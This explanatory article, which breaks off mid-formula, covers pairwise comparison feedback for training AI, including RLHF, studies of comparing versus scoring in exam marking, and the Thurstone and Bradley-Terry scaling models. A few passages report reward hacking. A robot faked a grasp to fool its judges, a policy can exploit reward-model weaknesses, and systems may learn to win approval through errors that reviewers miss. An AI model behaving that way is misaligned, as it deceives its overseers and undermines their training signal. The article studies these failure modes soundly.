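# Comparison feedback for overseeing AI on tasks that are hard to evaluate precisely

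## What comparison feedback is

Comparison feedback is a way of telling an AI system what people want from it. A person picks the better of two of the system's outputs, and training uses many such choices to change how the system behaves. Developers use it mainly for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. It is one of the standard methods for training the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

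In an early example from 2017, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind used comparison feedback to train a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip and land upright. A person watched two video clips of the robot at a time, each a second or two long, and picked the one that came closer to a backflip. At first neither clip looked much like a backflip because the robot was moving at random. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that about 900 of these choices, less than an hour's work, were enough for the robot to do one backflip after another.

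The researchers could instead have used a formula that scores the backflip from the positions and speeds of the robot's joints. Nobody has a definition of a good backflip to copy into such a formula, but it is possible to improvise one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of the work, includes a formula that its researchers spent two hours writing. It multiplies a measure of backward roll by a factor that grows with height and with two lesser quantities. A robot that learned from this formula did flip, but "a lot less" elegantly than the robot that learned from a person's choices.

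The researchers could also have asked the person to mark every clip out of ten. But choosing between a two and a three for a robot that tips over backwards and lands on its head is arbitrary, and the same person may choose differently twenty clips later. Picking the better of two clips avoids this problem.

### The vocabulary

The person watching the clips is the judge, the one who evaluates the system's work. A judge can also be another AI system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a language model read two answers and a written principle, then choose between the answers. The alternatives are what the judge evaluates, such as two clips, two essays, or two answers to the same question. A comparison is a verdict on which of two alternatives is better. A score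 is a number the judge gives to one alternative on its own.

A comparison can also include a number. Lambert shows a form on which judges rate a pair of answers from 1 to 5, where 1 means that answer A is much better and 5 means that answer B is much better. This is still a comparison because the number rates one answer relative to the other, so two excellent answers and two terrible ones can both get a 3. Many training procedures keep only which answer was preferred and discard how much better it was.

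Quality is how good an alternative is by the standard the judge ought to apply. The judge's verdict is only evidence of how the alternatives compare in quality. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer in a pair is often incorrect. Both answers may be wrong, and the judge may prefer one because it is less wrong or more clearly written.

The verdict also leaves out the judge's reasons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a collection of real judgements. Two language models were asked to name the president of South Africa. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The judge preferred the second answer, which had the right name, but the comparison gives a training procedure no information about whether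 the judge chose it for the name or for the polite caution.

In machine learning, a policy is the system being trained, seen as a rule that turns situations into actions, or prompts into answers. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error. The policy acts and receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the points scored. A backflip has no points, so the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second model that learns to predict judges' verdicts. When the judges are people, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

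Besides comparisons, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists demonstrations, ratings, critiques and comments in ordinary language as feedback that people can give, but notes that reward models typically learn from comparisons. Demonstrations are hard to give for the robot because nobody has a body like its. For written answers, Liu and colleagues say that it is often much easier to compare two candidates than to write an ideal answer from scratch.

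Researchers in this field often describe their work as oversight, by which they mean giving a system feedback that steers it towards what people want, mostly while it is still in training. Christiano and colleagues use the word this way when they write that their method requires less human oversight, since their judges had to look at less than 1% of what the systems did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses "scalable oversight" for the problem of getting a reliable reward when human supervision is scarce or the supervisors are less capable than the system.

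Regulators usually use "oversight" differently from AI researchers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define such oversight as monitoring a system in use and intervening when there is reason to. A senior radiologist who overrules an AI tool's reading of a head scan is overseeing it in this sense. If the same radiologist reads two draft reports from a model in training and picks the better one, that is oversight in the researchers' sense, which is the one that matters for comparison feedback. The two senses overlap a little, because Gaube and colleagues count retraining a system as a possible intervention.

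### Why a task can be hard to evaluate

People call a task "hard to evaluate" for at least three different reasons, which are easy to confuse. How much a comparison helps depends on which reason applies.

Some goals are hard to specify but easy to recognise. People can easily see whether a table is clean, but it is hard to define "clean" in terms of a robot's sensor readings. Christiano and colleagues use this example to explain why they wanted an alternative to formulas. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give another example, spotting a bus in a picture, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They call tasks without clear criteria "fuzzy", in contrast to "crisp" tasks such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success.

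A judge's preferences are less necessary for crisp tasks. When a program can check the answer, developers can use the result as the reward. Lambert describes this as a separate, newer branch of training that now exists alongside RLHF.

The missing formula is a reason to ask a judge, but not a reason to ask for comparisons in particular. Someone who recognises a clean table could press a thumbs-up button instead.

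The argument for comparisons is that quality is often easier to rank than to score. A cook who tastes two versions of a soup may know at once which one to serve, but would have to invent a number if asked to mark each out of a hundred. With comparison feedback, evaluators can report which option is better without making up a score.

Ranking is not always easy either. In February 2025, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and the book includes both. Most readers could pick one, but many would struggle to defend their choice, and two readers could disagree without either being mistaken. A question about a president's name has a factual answer, but it is not clear what would make one poem better than the other, apart from the judges' preferences.

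A judge cannot assess some work at all. Suppose a car owner takes a strange engine noise to two garages and gets two different diagnoses. The owner can say which mechanic sounded surer or explained things more clearly, but not which one is right. Even if the repair stops the noise, the owner may never find out whether the engine needed the expensive part. The owner can still give a verdict, and once recorded it looks the same as the cook's.

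Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks of this sort "hard to supervise", meaning that human judgement of them is systematically flawed. If car owners' mistakes were random, they would tend to cancel out, and a poll of a thousand owners would lean towards the right diagnosis as long as each owner did slightly better than chance. But if nearly all of them trust the confident mechanic, a bigger poll only makes the wrong answer look better supported. Experts can make systematic mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues cite the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a new theory forced them to change their minds. They conclude that for such tasks human approval does not indicate correctness, so training directly on human feedback is not enough. They also expect this training to leave a system with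 the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, because the system learns to win approval.

Whether a judge can assess something depends on the judge and on what the judge gets to see, as well as on the task. Even a goal as easy to recognise as picking up an object can be misjudged. OpenAI describes a robot that learned to hold its empty hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp because the judges could not see depth on the flat video. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue, which fixed this particular problem. Tasks can also become harder to judge over time. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to happen with AI research as the systems that produce it grow more capable and their experiments more elaborate.

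The case for comparisons is strongest when the judge can recognise or rank good work, and it is in doubt when the judge cannot assess the work. Comparisons may still help in that situation. For example, seeing two diagnoses side by side may prompt a car owner to ask a question that neither would have prompted alone. But the comparison does not teach the owner about engines, so the owner needs to get that knowledge elsewhere to judge well.

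### From a verdict to a trained system

The route from judgement to trained system has four steps: sample alternatives, compare them, fit or compute a signal, and update the policy.

The alternatives normally come from the policy itself. Running the same prompt through a language model more than once gives different answers because the model picks its words partly at random. Developers could use text from other models instead, but Lambert reports that verdicts on output from the current model, or a close relative, are particularly important for effective training, since models differ in how they tend to write. Developers also have to choose which pairs to show the judge. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and chose the pairs on which these disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

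The judge then compares the two clips. In the 2017 experiments, the screen had four buttons: left is better, right is better, it's a tie, and can't tell. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) includes a picture of them. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip. The researchers dropped the pairs marked "can't tell", which is a reasonable way to handle work that a judge cannot assess, provided the judge notices the problem. A judge who mistook the fake grasp for a real one would have had no reason to press "can't tell".

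The verdicts then have to become a signal that an algorithm can use. A person can't judge everything the policy does. During the hour or so of judging for the backflip, the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Researchers therefore fit a reward model, which means finding hidden scores for the alternatives that best explain which of them won. The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s, and AI researchers mostly use a later form, the Bradley-Terry model. After learning from a few hundred pairs, the reward model can score clips that no judge has watched. The policy trains on these scores, although the judge only compares clips. Some newer methods, of which direct preference optimisation is the best known, skip the reward model and compute the change to the policy directly from the pairs.

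Updating the policy means adjusting it to make whatever the signal favours more likely. With language models, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The reward model is only a stand-in for the judge, and Liu and colleagues explain that a policy trained hard to raise its reward may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

The four steps can run once or many times. For the backflip, they ran continuously, and the judge received new clips while the robot was still learning from earlier verdicts. Leike and colleagues found that stopping the judging early was risky. The policy kept reaching situations the reward model had no feedback on. The reward model sometimes overvalued these situations, and training then pushed the policy towards them.

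## Why people may find it easier to compare than to score

Psychologists proposed in the 1920s, long before AI training, that people compare more reliably than they score. Much of the later evidence comes from education, where researchers have tried grading exams by comparison.

### What comparing spares the judge

As with the robot clips, a judge who scores essays has to apply the same private scale from the first to the last. After a run of weak essays, a teacher may give a seven to work that would have earned a six an hour earlier. Comparing essays doesn't require such a scale. Jones gives an everyday example in *Validity objections to comparative judgement*. People are bad at stating a room's temperature in degrees Celsius, but good at telling whether it is colder inside or outside.

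Judges also differ in how strict they are. Suppose one essay deserves a nine and another deserves a seven. A strict teacher who takes two marks off everything gives the better essay a seven, and a lenient teacher who adds one mark gives the worse essay an eight, so the worse essay scores higher. If either teacher compares the two essays, the strictness or leniency affects both equally and the better essay wins. *Marking reliability studies 2017* (Holmes, Black and Morin, 2017), a study for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, points out that comparison also removes the effect of some judges' habit of avoiding the top and bottom of a scale.

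A teacher's strictness cancels out in a comparison only if it applies equally to both essays. A teacher who is harsh only about untidy handwriting will still favour the tidier essay.

A judge comparing two alternatives can also ignore anything else that affects both equally. For example, if two students answer the same badly worded question, a judge scoring one answer has to decide how much allowance to make for the wording, but a judge comparing the two answers does not.

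A comparison isn't guaranteed to be more accurate than a score. A judge could compare two essays by mentally scoring each one and picking the higher, and an error in either score could then lead to the wrong choice. Comparing helps most if people who see two things together judge them in some way other than scoring each one separately.

The psychologist Donald Laming wrote in a 2004 book that "all judgments are comparisons of one thing with another." On this view, a teacher who gives an essay a six is still comparing it with remembered essays or an imagined standard. Asking judges to compare two essays replaces the memory or imagined standard with a real essay that they can all see.

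Education researchers often quote that sentence. In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) point out that these researchers rarely quote the rest of the claim, that "these judgments are little better than ordinal". An ordinal judgement puts things in order without measuring how far apart they are. Laming thought that people compare better than they score, but did not think they were good at either. Laming spends much of the book describing how human judgement goes wrong, and warns that people without an objective basis for a comparison are easily swayed by others' suggestions. For exams, Laming advised setting only questions that examiners can mark objectively.

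### Seven simple tasks

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the claim on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They set seven tasks, recruited 100 people for each, and assigned each person at random to score or compare. The scorers typed a number for every item. The others saw the same items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the larger number.

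Five of the tasks had right answers. People estimated the proportion of a box that a circle filled, the age of someone in a photograph, the distance between two American cities, and the frequency of a piano note, and they counted the misspelled words in a paragraph. The other two tasks were matters of opinion. People rated advertising taglines for a product and the relevance of pictures to a search for "Internet".

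The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons. If someone guessed 40 for the person in one photograph and 35 for the person in the next, the researchers counted this as judging the first person older. They counted two equal guesses as half an error. For the two tasks without right answers, they defined error as how often people's judgments differed from each other.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
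|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

People who compared made fewer errors on every task and finished sooner than people who scored. The gap was widest for city distances. When people typed in a number for each distance, their answers put the wrong distance ahead in 46% of pairs, which is little better than tossing a coin. People who picked the longer distance directly were wrong 17% of the time, and took 84 seconds instead of 305. Part of the time saved may come from giving fewer answers, since one choice covers two items.

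On two tasks, the two groups had similar error rates. For taglines the rates were 29% and 31%, and some of the disagreement is probably due to taste, which no question format can remove. For spelling they were 40% and 46%, so both groups did little better than chance. People comparing two paragraphs still have to find the mistakes in both. The people who compared spent 144 seconds on the eight paragraphs, while those who scored spent 525, which suggests that many of those who compared skimmed instead of counting mistakes.

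Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by scoring each and checking which score is higher. If they did, these results would be odd, because scores can be sorted into a ranking and so should contain everything that comparisons contain and more. Information theory has a similar theorem, the data-processing inequality, by which processing data cannot add information to it. Someone who pictures a map of the United States, however, can see that Seattle is farther from Miami than Denver is from Chicago, without knowing either distance in miles. A person who has to type a number of miles for each pair in turn may never use the map in this way.

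The experiment also rules out strictness and leniency as explanations for the gap, because each converted verdict came from two scores by the same person. Someone who overestimated every distance by half would still have put them all in the right order. The gap could instead arise because people apply their own scales inconsistently, or because they think about the question differently when comparing than when scoring.

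A single comparison gives less information than a good score, because it has only two possible answers. To see which method works better after pooling, the researchers took three of the tasks and repeatedly combined the answers of five people drawn at random from each group. They put the estimates and the true values on a common scale from -1 to 1 and measured the average squared error. Comparisons had lower error for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Scores had slightly lower error for spelling (0.350 against 0.358), but that difference was much smaller than the variation from one draw to the next. When the researchers checked only the order of the items, comparisons did better on all three tasks.

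Shah and colleagues also prove that pooled comparisons beat pooled scores when the errors in comparing are small enough. They advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one. Known answers may not be available for work that nobody can evaluate precisely.

### Exam essays

An essay takes several minutes to judge, compared with a few seconds for a circle. The largest body of evidence on comparing such complex work comes from exam marking, where researchers call the method comparative judgement. An examiner reads two candidates' written answers, called scripts, and chooses the better one. The Bradley-Terry model then converts many such choices by many examiners into a score for each script.

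In England, one examiner usually marks each essay against a detailed written scheme. Examiners often disagree about essays, so exam boards have a reason to look for alternatives. Holmes and colleagues found that, on three history questions about source material, two examiners' rank orders typically had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Comparative judgement looks much more reliable than this. *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring* (Steedle and Ferrara, 2016) reports a new study and reviews earlier exercises. According to Kelly and colleagues, the review covered 16 exercises from 1998 to 2015, with reliabilities from 0.73 to 0.99.

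The measure behind these figures is called scale separation reliability. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023), a guide by two advocates of the method, explains how to calculate it. Researchers start with the variance of the scripts' final scores, which measures how spread out they are. They subtract the average squared error of the scores, then divide the result by the variance. If the variance is 4 and the average squared error is 1, the reliability is 0.75. Researchers usually treat 0.7 as the minimum acceptable value.

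The reliability of these judgements is not directly comparable with a correlation between two examiners, and it does not measure whether the judges were right. In one exercise that Kelly and colleagues describe, students and teachers separately compared written work about a chemistry experiment. Reliability was 0.89 for the students and 0.87 for the teachers, even though the students gave more weight to factual recall and the teachers gave more weight to scientific explanation.

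How researchers choose the pairs can also inflate the reliability figure. Some exercises use adaptive pairing, in which software picks each new pair based on the verdicts so far, to avoid wasting examiners' time on pairs with an obvious winner. In a study of 150 English essays, adaptive pairing produced a reliability of 0.97 and random pairing produced 0.72, but the scores from adaptive pairing were no better at predicting how the same students did in other English assessments. Benton and Gallacher (2018), who report these figures in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, do not find it credible that reliability could really rise so much without improving the predictions. Jones and Davies advise choosing pairs at random.

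### Better verdicts, or more of them?

Even without adaptive pairing, it is unclear why comparative judgement is reliable. *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks* gives two explanations. Supporters of the method think that examiners judge better when they have two scripts in front of them. Benton and Gallacher think that it works because many examiners look at each script and a statistical model combines their verdicts, neither of which usually happens in ordinary marking.

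This test was possible because other researchers had already used several methods to assess the same 150 essays. The essays came from a GCSE, an exam that students in England usually sit at 16. Sixteen examiners had compared random pairs of essays. Another 17 had marked every essay in the usual way, without comparing them.

Benton and Gallacher used the marks to rebuild the comparisons. If the first judge had compared essay 131 with essay 20, they looked up the marks the first marker had given those essays and declared the one with the higher mark the winner. If the marks were equal, they chose the winner at random. They did this for every comparison in the exercise and then ran the usual statistics.

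The researchers checked each method by how well its scores matched the same students' English language coursework and English literature results. The table gives these correlations and the examiners' time. "Adjusted" means they corrected each mark for how strict the marker was and how widely that marker spread the marks.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Minutes per essay | Match with coursework | Match with literature |
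|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average of two marks, adjusted | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of all 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The rebuilt comparisons did about as well as the real ones, so seeing two essays together did not make examiners more accurate in this study. If anything, the test favoured the real comparisons, because the examiners who made them had marked this exam paper before and the 17 markers had not. Real comparisons were more accurate than a single mark, but adjusting the mark for the marker's habits closed between a third and a half of that gap.

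Comparing was about four times as fast per essay, though. An examiner took about 3.5 minutes to compare two essays and about 7 minutes to mark one (the 7 minutes is a rough estimate from a questionnaire). But each essay needed many comparisons, so the whole exercise took slightly longer than marking every essay three times. Its scores were about as good as those from marking every essay twice.

Benton and Gallacher also checked whether examiners take a shortcut when comparing essays by favoring longer ones, and found no sign of it. Very short essays did worse under both methods, and very long ones had no advantage under either.

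Their main result seems to contradict the experiments with circles and city distances, where direct comparisons did clearly better than comparisons derived from scores. This may be because examiners, who have a written scheme and years of practice, use steadier scales than people who guess distances in miles. If so, comparing helps most where judges have no established scale.

An undated preprint, *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, reanalyzes published studies, replacing the statistical model with something close to a count of how many comparisons each piece of work won. The simpler scores were less reliable or less valid in only about a fifth of cases, which suggests that the model often matters less than Benton and Gallacher thought. This result does not affect their other point, that each script is looked at many more times.

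### Counting the examiners' time

Supporters of comparative judgement often say that each judgement is quick. Kelly and colleagues cite a study of primary school writing in which the faster half of the judging times averaged 3 minutes 15 seconds per comparison, while detailed marking would have taken 15 to 20 minutes per script. In another study, examiners took 33 seconds to compare two experimental reports and 51 seconds to mark one.

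Those figures compare one verdict with one mark, but a script needs more than one verdict. Jones and Davies give a common guideline of ten comparisons for every script in the exercise, but suggestions range from five to 17. At that rate of ten, the school writing would take more than half an hour per script, and the experimental reports would take five and a half minutes each instead of 51 seconds.

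Holmes and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about time. For each of three history questions, they had 12 to 15 examiners judge 60 answers both by comparing random pairs on a screen and by ranking all 60, using six or seven sample answers as reference points. A smaller group of examiners had already marked the answers in the usual way.

Ranking the answers produced hardly more agreement than marking them. The average correlation with the principal examiner's order was 0.59 for ranking and 0.57 for marking, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers combined the judgments, all three methods gave similar orders.

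The researchers then discarded comparisons at random to see how few they needed. For one of the questions, about four comparisons per answer predicted the students' marks on another history paper as well as a single mark did, and five predicted them as well as two marks did. They estimated that five comparisons per answer would take about 12.5 minutes, while marking the answer twice would take up to 30 minutes.

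That would be a large saving, but the researchers did not time the marking, and their estimate assumes it took about as long as the ranking. They also found that the statistical model was close to breaking down with so few comparisons, so an exam board would need a safety margin.

A newer study, *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026), had better data on time. Fifteen experienced GCSE English examiners used two comparison-based methods, and ten of them also tried a simplified form of marking. Software timed all three methods, while the time for ordinary marking came from records of the real exam. A comparison took 3.65 minutes, and ordinary marking took 8.92 minutes per essay.

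Walland and Benton wanted a reliability of at least 0.7 and a correlation of at least 0.7 with the students' marks on another essay. Comparisons met both conditions when each essay appeared in about ten pairs. With four pairs per essay, the reliability was 0.38. Judging 1,000 essays at ten pairs per essay would take 304 hours, about twice the 149 hours needed to mark each essay once.

The simplified marking gave better results for the time it took. Examiners spent 3.13 minutes per essay choosing one broad level for content and another for accuracy, without deciding on an exact mark within each level. Three examiners working this way would need 157 hours to mark 1,000 essays, and their combined scores met both conditions.

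Each method in the study used a different set of essays, and the differences in correlation between the new methods were small enough to be chance. Still, the study raises the possibility that some of the benefit people attribute to comparing comes from asking several judges for a quick judgement, which could also be a rough score. Older studies of comparative judgement mostly left this possibility open, because they compared quick choices with slow, detailed marking.

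Judging time aside, comparative judgement may need less training than scoring and no detailed marking scheme. But students who want to know why they got a low grade learn little from a list of the essays that judges preferred to theirs.

### The dispute over the rationale

Kelly and colleagues mainly criticise the reasons researchers give for using comparative judgement. These researchers often state that people compare better than they score and call this a well-established principle of psychology, but they rarely support it with anything except citations of Laming or of Thurstone's work from the 1920s. Thurstone used short statements and handwriting samples, which people can judge almost at once, and he doubted that the method would suit items that differ greatly from each other. Kelly and colleagues also object when researchers justify the method by its psychology and then treat the psychology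 as unimportant because the method works in practice.

Kelly and colleagues also criticise an argument that they call "intrinsic validity". Comparative judgement usually has no marking scheme, and some supporters see this as a strength. If experts agree that one piece of work is more creative than another, they argue, there can hardly be better evidence that it is. Kelly and colleagues reply that researchers seldom explain who counts as an expert. Researchers also sometimes discard the verdicts of judges who disagree with the rest, which is hard to justify if the method's validity comes from combining experts' views. And a school-leaver who has lost a university place is unlikely to accept "the experts preferred other essays" as a reason.

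Jones and Inglis (2023) published their reply, *The validity of comparative judgement*, on a university blog because the journal does not publish responses to its articles. They largely agree that intrinsic validity would be a weak basis for changing how schools assess students, but they deny ever relying on it and are surprised to find their work among the examples. One of the studies that Kelly and colleagues cite was a randomised trial that measured students' understanding by both comparative judgement and a standard test, to see whether the results matched.

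Jones and Inglis list other checks of this kind. Scores from comparisons have generally correlated with grades and teachers' estimates, as they should. Among secondary school students, scores for mathematics reflected their numeracy, not their writing skill. Writing skill did affect the scores of primary school children, so the method was partly measuring writing instead of mathematics.

This is evidence that comparative judgement can measure what it is meant to measure, but not that people compare better than they score. Jones and Inglis do not discuss that second claim. Jones does in the paper with the room temperature example, citing a study of secondary school students who assessed each other's work. Agreement between judges was effectively zero when the students gave scores, with an average correlation of -0.02, and 0.86 when they compared.

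The gap is large, but the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Jones and Davies explain that researchers usually calculate agreement for comparisons by splitting the judges into two groups and comparing the groups' pooled results. If the study did this, some of the 0.86 comes from pooling. The result still fits the idea that comparing helps people who haven't practised using a marking scale, since students have much less experience of marking than examiners.

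Jones also acknowledges that advocates of comparative judgement wrote the vast majority of the research on its use in education, and welcomes Kelly and colleagues' article for that reason. Kelly and colleagues do not claim that the method is fundamentally flawed, and they expect that other fields have evidence for its psychological basis. The experiments by Shah and colleagues provide such evidence, at least for simple items.

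### Long scripts and private marks

A judge can see two circles at once but has to read two essays one after the other, and so must compare the second with a memory of the first. Tom Bramley, an exams researcher quoted by Kelly and colleagues, suggested that judges of long scripts may therefore fall back on an internal standard, which comparing was supposed to make unnecessary. Reading order may also matter, since the first script can influence the judge's view of the second. *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* (2022) also mentions a concern that comparing may demand more mental effort from examiners.

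For *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, Leech and Chambers (2022) watched ten examiners over video calls for 30 to 40 minutes each and asked them to think aloud as they ranked GCSE physical education scripts in groups of four. The examiners were told to judge the scripts as a whole, and not to re-mark them using the marking scheme.

Seven of the ten kept consulting the marking scheme anyway. Three marked every script in full and added up the marks. One examiner, who was keeping notes of the marks on paper, said, "When I know it says don't mark it, but…" Nine of the ten also made remarks that compared one script with another. The tenth ranked the scripts only by their totals.

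The task encouraged marking because the exam paper had many short questions, the examiners were used to marking it, and each group mixed scripts from two years' exams. Examiners who compare two essays on the same question may behave differently. The examiners in this study may also have been more thorough than usual because someone was watching them.

If an examiner privately marks two scripts and reports only which mark is higher, the comparison contains less information than the marks, and any drift in the examiner's scale between the first script and the second can still affect the verdict. It would make more sense to ask for the marks. Shah and colleagues' results seemed to contradict this argument, but they made sense if people compare without first forming two scores. Someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell which examiners marked the scripts first.

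There is direct evidence that people compare short, simple items more accurately than they score them. Shah and colleagues found this on all five tasks with known answers. For long pieces of work, researchers have shown that comparing can be quicker than detailed marking, and that many comparisons together rank essays much as marking does. They have not shown that trained examiners judge two essays better side by side than separately, and Benton and Gallacher found no advantage when they tested this. The robot clips in the backflip experiment lasted a second or two, so they were more like the circles than the essays. A judge choosing between two long reports by a language model is more like the physical education examiners, and may also end up scoring each report privately.

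## How comparisons become a scale, and what the scale leaves out

Exam researchers and AI developers can turn comparisons into scores because judges disagree. If nine in ten judges prefer one essay to another, the two essays probably differ more in quality than if only six in ten preferred it. Thurstone worked out how to turn such proportions into distances on a scale in the 1920s, and the usual methods today are closely related to his.

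### Thurstone's model

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days won't always pick the same one. He supposed that each sample has a fixed quality on a hidden scale, but that its apparent quality varies from one viewing to the next, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the fixed value. The judge picks whichever sample looks better at that moment, so the choice changes more often when the two samples are closer in quality.

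He described five versions of the model, called Cases I to V, with more simplifying assumptions at each step. Case V is the simplest. It assumes that the apparent quality of every item varies by the same amount, and that a judge's impression of one item does not affect the impression of the other. The gap between two items is then:

quality of A − quality of B = 1.414 × z

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve where the area to the left equals the share of comparisons that A wins. If A wins half the time, z and the gap are both 0. If A wins 75% of the time, z is 0.67 and the gap is 0.95. The factor 1.414 is the square root of two, which appears because each comparison involves two varying impressions. The unit of the scale is the standard deviation of a single item's apparent quality.

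Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", since impressions of some items vary more than impressions of others. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he gave an example with three handwriting samples. Impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. B beats A in 71% of comparisons and C beats B equally often, but the gap between B and C is 1.5 times as large as the gap between A and B. Case V would make the two gaps equal. An unusual essay that some readers admire and others dislike could cause the same problem.

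### The Bradley-Terry model

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that replaces the bell curve with a formula that is easier to work with. If a and b are the hidden scores of A and B, then:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of wins for each loss. If A has score a and B has score b, the odds that A beats B are e^(a − b), where e is about 2.718. The gap between the scores is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds. Chess ratings use the same formula with different units.

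Suppose judges prefer essay A to essay B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and essay B to essay C in 60 of 100. The odds that A beats B are 75 to 25, or 3, and the odds that B beats C are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Adding the two score gaps means multiplying the odds, so the odds that A beats C should be 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. That is a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82%, although nobody has compared A with C. If C has a score of 0, B has 0.41 and A has 1.50.

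Thurstone's Case V gives nearly the same answer. Its gaps of 0.95 and 0.36 add up to 1.31, which also means that A beats C about 82% of the time. Both models could be wrong about A and C, since each assumes that one number per essay is enough, which rules out circular preferences.

Training a reward model uses the same formula. A neural network scores each of the two answers, and training adjusts the network to make the judge's choice more probable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in reward.

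### What the verdicts have to contain

Adding 10 to every essay's score doesn't change the gaps between scores, so the predictions stay the same. A score of 1.5 therefore has no meaning on its own. Researchers usually choose the zero point by convention, for example by setting the average score to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device", and recommends checking how well it predicts new comparisons instead of interpreting its raw scores.

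Comparisons must also link every item to all the others, directly or through a chain. If judges compare essays from two schools, but each essay only with others from the same school, a statistician could add any number to all of one school's scores and fit the verdicts equally well. The same problem is more widespread with language models. Judges normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so no verdict links an answer about tax law to a poem about a goldfish. A reward model will score both, but the difference between the scores comes from how the network happens to generalise, not from a judge's verdict.

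Even when comparisons link all the items, the accuracy of the scores depends on which pairs the judges see. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, calculated the worst-case total squared error for different patterns of pairs. The error grows with the square of the number of items if judges compare all possible pairs equally often, or if they compare everything with one central item. If they only compare each item with the next one in a line, it grows at least with the cube, because small errors add up along the line. The researchers also tried five patterns with online workers, who judged circle areas, ages and city distances. Comparing all pairs generally gave the most accurate results and the line the least accurate.

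Finally, the judges have to disagree sometimes. Suppose A beats B in all 100 comparisons. A gap of 5 on the Bradley-Terry scale would produce 100 straight wins about half the time, and a gap of 10 would do so more than 99% of the time. However large the gap, a larger one fits the verdicts better, so there is no finite estimate. The same thing happens if the essays in one group win every comparison with essays in another. Researchers can get a finite estimate by capping the scores or adding a penalty for extreme ones, but the size of the gap then depends on the cap or penalty.

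Very lopsided results are unreliable even when they aren't unanimous. If A wins 99 comparisons out of 100, the estimated gap is 4.6, and changing one win to a loss would cut it to 3.9. If A wins 55, the gap is 0.20, and the same change would cut it only to 0.16. Thurstone made the same point about shares of 99% and 55%, and worked out how much less weight the lopsided one should get.

Because the scores are based on how often the judges disagree, they measure quality in units of the judges' inconsistency. If the judges in the worked example took more care and A beat B 90 times instead of 75, the gap would double from 1.1 to 2.2, even though the essays hadn't changed.

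### When comparing beats scoring

A single comparison gives less information than a good score, but people seem to make fewer errors when they compare. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah and colleagues proved a theorem about whether the lost information or the reduced error matters more when researchers pool many judgements.

They assumed that a judge who scores an item reports its true quality plus a random error, with a standard deviation of s. If the judges spread their scores evenly over the items, the average squared error of the pooled scores is:

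(number of items / number of judgements) × s²

With 10 items, 100 scores and an s of 2, that comes to 0.4. For comparisons they used Thurstone's model, in which the random error applies to the difference between two items and has a standard deviation of c. If the judges see every pair equally often, the error of the best possible estimate is:

(number of items / number of judgements) × c² × K

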